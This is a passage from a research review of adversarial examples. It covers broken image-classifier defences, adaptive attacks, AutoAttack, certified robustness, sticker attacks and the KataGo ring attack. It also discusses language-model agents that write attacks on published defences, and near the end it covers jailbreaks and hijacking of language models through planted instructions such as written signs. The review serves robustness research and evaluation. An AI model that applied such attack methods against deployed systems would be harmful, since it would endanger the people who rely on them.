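- Some include a step like rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real step but calculates the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function.
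- Some make random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs, as in the design of printed objects that work from many angles.
- Some pass the image through a long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

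With these techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the methods.

| Defence | Images | Designers' test | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
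| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable pixel patterns | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed one attack, which averages over many more random choices, as computationally impossible. That attack later reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

Combining the encoding of brightness values with adversarial training gave 80% accuracy in the designers' test but 30% in the new one. Adversarial training alone reached 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it weakened the attack used during training and the network never learned from strong adversarial examples. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either.

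They also list five signs that something is wrong with a test:

- a single gradient step fools the network more often than many steps do;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks;
- some images resist even when there is no limit on the perturbation;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

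Each of these signs should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For example, an attacker with full access can always also run a black-box attack, and one with no limit on the size of the change can replace the picture altogether. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might be incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise later researchers for treating it as a sufficient test.

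### Attacks tailored to the defence

Most researchers adopted the adaptive attack as a remedy, meaning an attack designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from major conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. They needed no new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

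One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is valid only over a minute distance. The designers intended this effect, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined the defense with adversarial training. They had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and attacks transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

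Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores change unusually. This catches many standard adversarial examples, because they tend to be either very close to the decision boundary or labelled with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by altering each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The simplest version of this attack reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% reported by the designers to 17%, and the rate fell to zero when the attack also accounted for the noise.

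Adding more defences doesn't reliably help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations and found them hardly more resistant than their individual parts.

Tramèr and colleagues claim that the original tests of the thirteen defences could not support the published figures. They don't claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. They also conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

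### AutoAttack

An automatic test can catch common mistakes in robustness evaluations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to get wrong. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and halve the step size at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, they continue from the best point found so far. One of the two uses the ordinary loss. The other uses

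−(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

which stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by 100. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, with the true class first, it is −2/3, and for 300, 100 and 0 it is −2/3 again. The trick that made distillation look robust therefore doesn't work against this attack. The remaining two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes.

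Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

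The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) shows why the leaderboard needs both. It is a classifier that processes an image at several resolutions at once and combines the predictions of several of its layers. Its designers tested it on up to 1,024 test images with the full AutoAttack, including the version for defences that use randomness. A few months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concluded that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients, and that attacks tailored to the defence were much more successful.

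The re-evaluation also cites a 2025 note on implementation errors in recent adaptive attacks on this type of defence. If an attack program changes an image by more than the budget allows, for example, a sound defence will look broken. Such errors are easier to find than an overlooked attack, because anyone can measure how far each altered image is from the original and run it through the network.

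### Language models that write the attacks

Experts have to tailor each attack by hand, so they can re-test only a few of the many published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course whose code is deliberately easy to follow. An agent, a language model that can run programs and revise its work, had to write an attack on each. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

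The agent worked through the task in four stages. The numbers show how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first round of tests, got through each stage:

1. run the defended network on an image (31);
2. obtain a gradient from it (22);
3. carry out a single-step attack (13);
4. extend that to an attack with many steps (11).

Many agents failed because of software problems that have little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Masked gradients were a more fundamental obstacle. When following the gradient did not lead to an adversarial example, the agents never found a way to repair the gradient.

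The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* adds Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents. The table gives the percentage of defences broken.

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although the models could have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training. (Giving a model the text of such a break did not significantly help it.) All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. A successful attack here also doesn't prove that the defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes ran simplified versions or used suboptimal settings.

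### Exact proofs and bounds

Even a perfect attacker's failure would be only circumstantial evidence that a network is robust. A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. For the four-pixel classifier, the proof takes one line. The absolute values of its weights add up to 2.2, so changing each pixel by less than 0.17 / 2.2, or about 0.077, cannot bring the score of 0.17 down to zero.

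Hidden units make this harder. Take a network with a single input x, which is 0.5 in the original and may change by 0.1, and two hidden units:

a = max(0, x − 0.45), b = max(0, x − 0.5), score = 0.02 + a − b.

A positive score gives the correct label. Exact verification checks each possible combination of active and inactive units. If units a and b are both inactive, the score is 0.02. If only a is active, the score is higher than 0.02, and if both are active, it is 0.07. Unit b can't be active alone. The score therefore never falls below 0.02, so the label stays correct.

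Two units that can each be active or inactive have at most four combinations of states, but 100 such units can have about 10³⁰. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units. This makes exact verification impractical for most large image networks.

A method that needs less computation calculates only a range for each unit and passes the ranges from layer to layer. Here a lies between 0 and 0.15 and b between 0 and 0.10, so the score is at least 0.02 + 0 − 0.10 = −0.08. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a wrong label. It combines the lowest a with the highest b, which can't occur together, because a is 0 only when x is 0.45 or less and b reaches 0.10 only when x is 0.6. In a deep network, this error can build up over the layers until the method can't prove anything, unless training has kept the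 ranges narrow.

A failed proof of this kind doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, and a failed attack doesn't show that there are none. Carlini and Wagner describe proofs as giving a lower bound on robustness and attacks as giving an upper bound. If a method can prove 30% of test images safe and the best attack leaves 50% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that networks with provable robustness were not yet competitive with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

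### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. It turns any classifier into a new one, which answers by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each noisy copy and take the most common label as the answer.
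3. Classify a fresh batch of noisy copies. From the share that gets the same label, calculate a cautious lower limit p for the share among all possible noisy copies.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is again the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Altering the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The share of correct votes drops fastest if all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case, the share falls from p to

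Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area below z. It reaches one half when r equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the share of correct votes is still at least 91% after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The same formula appeared earlier as the distance to the nearest error behind a flat boundary. There it was an estimate, whereas here it is a guarantee, because no other arrangement of the errors can change the vote sooner.

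The guarantee is statistical because p is estimated from a sample. A small sample limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. The table shows the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence when σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
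| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

*RRISE* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, and that certifying all 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, far too slow for a car that processes 20 frames a second. *RRISE* trains another network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its predictions so that the certified radii hold with high probability. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that take both images and text, and analyses how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer copies.

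### How large the certified changes are

A radius of 1.16 sounds generous for values between 0 and 1, but a photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Spread evenly, a change of that length moves each value by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003,

or about three quarters of one brightness level. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value, the radius would have to be about 12.2. Even if all of 100,000 copies got the same label, this would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Nothing in the picture would be recognisable.

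Converting an L2 radius to a limit on the change in each input shrinks it less when there are fewer inputs, but the reduction can still be considerable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to roughly 15 to 27 measurements of network traffic. An L2 radius of 0.05 covers changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 per measurement when all the measurements change at once, well below the 0.05 that the researchers wanted to withstand.

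Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the budget. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for an L2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Increasing the noise level σ allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy, because noisier copies are harder to classify.

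Some recent figures use other distances, so they can't be compared with these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. On CIFAR-10, it reports 86.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The new method is faster because it traces the noise through a linear approximation of the network near each image. If that approximation overstates how often the network answers correctly, it will overstate the radius too, so the large improvement should be checked independently.

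### A certificate and a sticker

Suppose a smoothed classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, with a certified radius of 1.16. Someone then puts a black sticker on a white part of the sign, covering 20×20 pixels, less than 1% of the photograph. The sticker changes 1,200 colour values from 1 to 0, so the change has an L2 length of √1,200, or about 35, which is about 30 times the certified radius. Even turning one white pixel black is a change of length 1.73, which is outside the radius. The classifier may well still recognise the sign, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

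An attacker can also exploit the difference between what the certificate measures and what people see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes, such as a faint shadow over the whole image, that are far larger than the certified radius but still look natural. The classifier can then certify the wrong label for the altered image. This doesn't disprove the mathematics, because a certificate shows only that a label is stable and doesn't show that it is correct.

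Stickers need a different proof, and Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one in 2020. In one version, the classifier labels the image from one narrow vertical strip at a time, and each strip counts as one vote. A sticker can change only the votes of the strips it touches. With 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a sticker 20 pixels wide touches at most 39. If 160 strips vote for "stop sign" and 60 for the runner-up, the sticker can at worst move 39 votes to the runner-up. "Stop sign" still wins by 121 votes to 99, whatever is printed on the sticker and wherever it is placed.

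This certificate covers the black sticker but not a faint change to the whole picture, which could affect every strip. It also applies to only one photograph. As a car approaches the sign, the same sticker covers more pixels and touches more strips, until the proof no longer holds.

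## Robustness beyond small changes to images

Robustness leaderboards and proofs cover only the changes that researchers choose to allow, which for images are mostly faint changes to pixels. In 2018, a group from Google Brain and Princeton looked for real cases in which an attacker would have to keep changes unnoticeable, and found none. Robustness research has since expanded to include images degraded by bad weather or poor cameras, as well as board games and language models.

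### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised papers that present defences against small perturbations as a contribution to security. Their argument has five premises:

1. Security research should start from a system that somebody would want to attack, and from what that attacker could do.
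2. Most attackers have a lot of freedom. They may have to preserve some content or avoid suspicion, but nobody compares their input with an original.
3. Attackers take the easiest route. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.
4. Even if a change has to go unnoticed, distances such as L∞ and L2 are poor measures of what people see. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large change by these measures.
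5. An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until one fails, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier.

They conclude that real attackers are rarely limited to small changes, and that robustness to such changes has no clear relationship to security unless one knows the attacker's limits. The table lists the kinds of attacker they considered for the second premise.

| What limits the attacker | Example |
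|---|---|
| The input must be indistinguishable from a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| The input must carry a certain kind of content | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

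People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture, as long as they can follow the fight.

The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues illustrate the fifth premise. An attacker who submitted random test images would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network, compared with about 21 for the ordinary one.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They allowed any change to the background but kept the digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged. Accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no access to the network's weights, caused an error after a median of six attempts.

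The third premise is the most open to exceptions. People soon notice a missing sign and replace it, whereas a subtler attack could remain in place for longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers can benefit from subtlety, but point out that the change doesn't need to be invisible. The road patch disguised as dirt, which came two years later, supports this point, because it had to look harmless to drivers but was many metres long.

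### What a small budget is good for

One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of the argument and set out his own view in it. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. In his view, designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. If a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker, then

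overall accuracy = (1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on ordinary images and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. If the ordinary network gets 95.2% of ordinary images right and every attacked image wrong, the robust network is more accurate overall once attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. Few image classifiers are likely to face that many attacks, but a rare error can matter more than a common one if it causes a crash.

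Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues (2019) gave a more general reply in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They agree that budgets that allow only small changes are highly limited and don't match real threats well. But they argue that such budgets give every test a clear correct answer, because a small enough change leaves the label the same, and that they let other researchers prove a claim wrong. They also argue that a network that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can also make a small one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call resistance to small changes necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

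This reply works only if the attacker can make the small changes. Someone with a printer can't adjust individual pixels in a car's camera, and most of the published sign attacks that researchers rebuilt in 2024 failed on production cars. A failure in the digital test therefore shows a weakness in the network, but not necessarily one that an attacker on the street could exploit.

Searching for the worst case is also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly.

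Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions relied on training directly for the chosen budget and did not seem to carry over. The digit classifier that failed when the background changed is an example. A small-budget test is therefore better for finding weak networks than for showing that a strong one is secure.

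### Blur, snow and noise

Gilmer and colleagues recommended testing networks on types of image change absent from their training, because the results are more reliable than estimates of the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a well-known test of this type, ImageNet-C. It alters ImageNet photographs with 15 computer-generated corruptions, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are not tailored to a particular network, and the score is an average rather than a worst case.

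For each corruption, the score divides a network's error rate by that of AlexNet, the 2012 network. A second score does the same but counts only the errors that the corruption adds. Suppose a network misreads 24% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, while AlexNet misreads 43.5% and 80%. The first score is 60/80, or 75%. The second is 36/36.5, or about 99%, because fog adds almost as many errors for this network as for AlexNet. The table gives the averages over all 15 corruptions.

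| Network | Errors on clean images | Errors on corrupted images, AlexNet = 100 | Added errors, AlexNet = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it was more accurate on clean ones. Corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. The two larger networks at the bottom of the table, however, were more robust.

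Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short image sequences in which an object gradually moves, tilts or changes size. When the size changed, ResNet-18 gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time. A sign changes size in a similar way in a car's camera images as the car approaches it.

Any such test omits some kinds of change. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. Computer-generated fog may also poorly represent the differences between collections of real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger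 and more varied collections helped most, but it still left most of the gap in performance.

### Whether adversarial training helps with natural change

Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether defences against adversarial examples also help with other changes to images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence, adversarial logit pairing, made a network's label change 41% less often in their image sequences, even though other researchers had already shown that attackers could defeat it. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary L∞ adversarial training could instead greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, especially those with fog or low contrast.

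Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy under all kinds of noise and many kinds of blur but reduces it under fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%. Noise changes values abruptly from one pixel to the next, whereas fog and contrast change large areas smoothly. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to abrupt changes but doesn't protect it against smooth ones. That reduced sensitivity also fits the link between errors on noisy images and nearby adversarial examples.

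*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a well-chosen budget improves average accuracy on corrupted images and does better than adding noise to the training images. This makes it a reasonable starting point for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is a poor choice for one that has to work in fog.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

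Recent commercial vision models learn from much larger and more varied datasets than the ImageNet models of 2020. If the finding of Taori and colleagues still holds, this should help them handle natural changes. Nie and colleagues' results on ten commercial models showed that it has not made them resistant to attacks. In a 2026 conference paper, Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small changes as largely unsolved.

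### A superhuman Go program

One might hope that a system will stop making such mistakes once it is good enough at its task. Go is a favourable place to test this, because programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. The rules also settle who has won, so there is no need for a budget to keep the correct answer clear. (A misleading position in Go isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because nobody has altered an existing input.)

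In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

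In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't access the weights or compute their gradient.

The researchers' first opponent beat KataGo, which was playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. But training against the corrected program produced a stronger opponent, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected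 the danger only one move before the capture.

This second opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move. But it was a weak player that lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

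A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose.

### Three defences in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect the program:

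- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training games, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a per cent.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat KataGo again.
- They trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case the older design was judging groups of stones too locally.

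They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table shows how often these won.

| Program | Opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Tricking it into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
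| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against opponents the programs had already played. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier opponents, but a new one found another version of the ring with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. People can easily see that these rings are all the same trick. Many defences for image classifiers also stopped known attacks but failed against new ones tailored to them.

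The separately trained opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so search and adversarial training together made this attack much less effective. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never discover them.

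### Why progress is harder to measure in language models

Language models also have worst-case inputs, which make them produce text that their developers have trained them to refuse, or follow instructions from someone other than the user. Signs with written commands, which misled some experimental driving systems, are an example of the second kind. Rando and colleagues argue that research on these failures is harder to assess than research on image classifiers, for several reasons:

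- It is often unclear whether an attack has succeeded. A panda is not a gibbon, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which can itself be wrong or open to attack.
- There is no natural budget. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so the change has to stay small. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so the attacker may write anything.
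- Automatic searches work less well on text than on pixels, and human experts still find some of the strongest attacks. When a search fails, that is therefore weaker evidence of robustness.
- A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single accuracy figure shows how much usefulness a defence has cost.
- Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

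These difficulties arise partly from following the advice to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues think that demonstrations on real systems are worthwhile when the potential harm is clear, but that scientific progress needs narrower problems with exact definitions, such as the earlier image problems that limited the size of the change. They offer this in response to the view that the field has simply moved on from toy problems to real ones.

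They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in worst-case robustness, which matters more as models become capable of greater harm.

### NIST, EU and UN rules

Standards and laws have begun to cover adversarial examples, though mostly in general terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples fall under "evasion", separate from attacks that tamper with training data or extract private information. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no threshold that a system must meet.

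Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify how large a change a system must withstand, which attacks to test it against or how accurate it must remain under attack, so its practical effect will depend heavily on technical standards.

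These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars. Article 2 of the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The Act only requires the European Commission to take Article 15 and related requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

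Car makers have to follow UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. They need a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. For each type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, reduce them and test whether the protections work. They must also monitor attacks on cars in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

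The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. It also defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on the road doesn't alter those components. A car maker could include altered signs and road patches in its risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't clearly require this.
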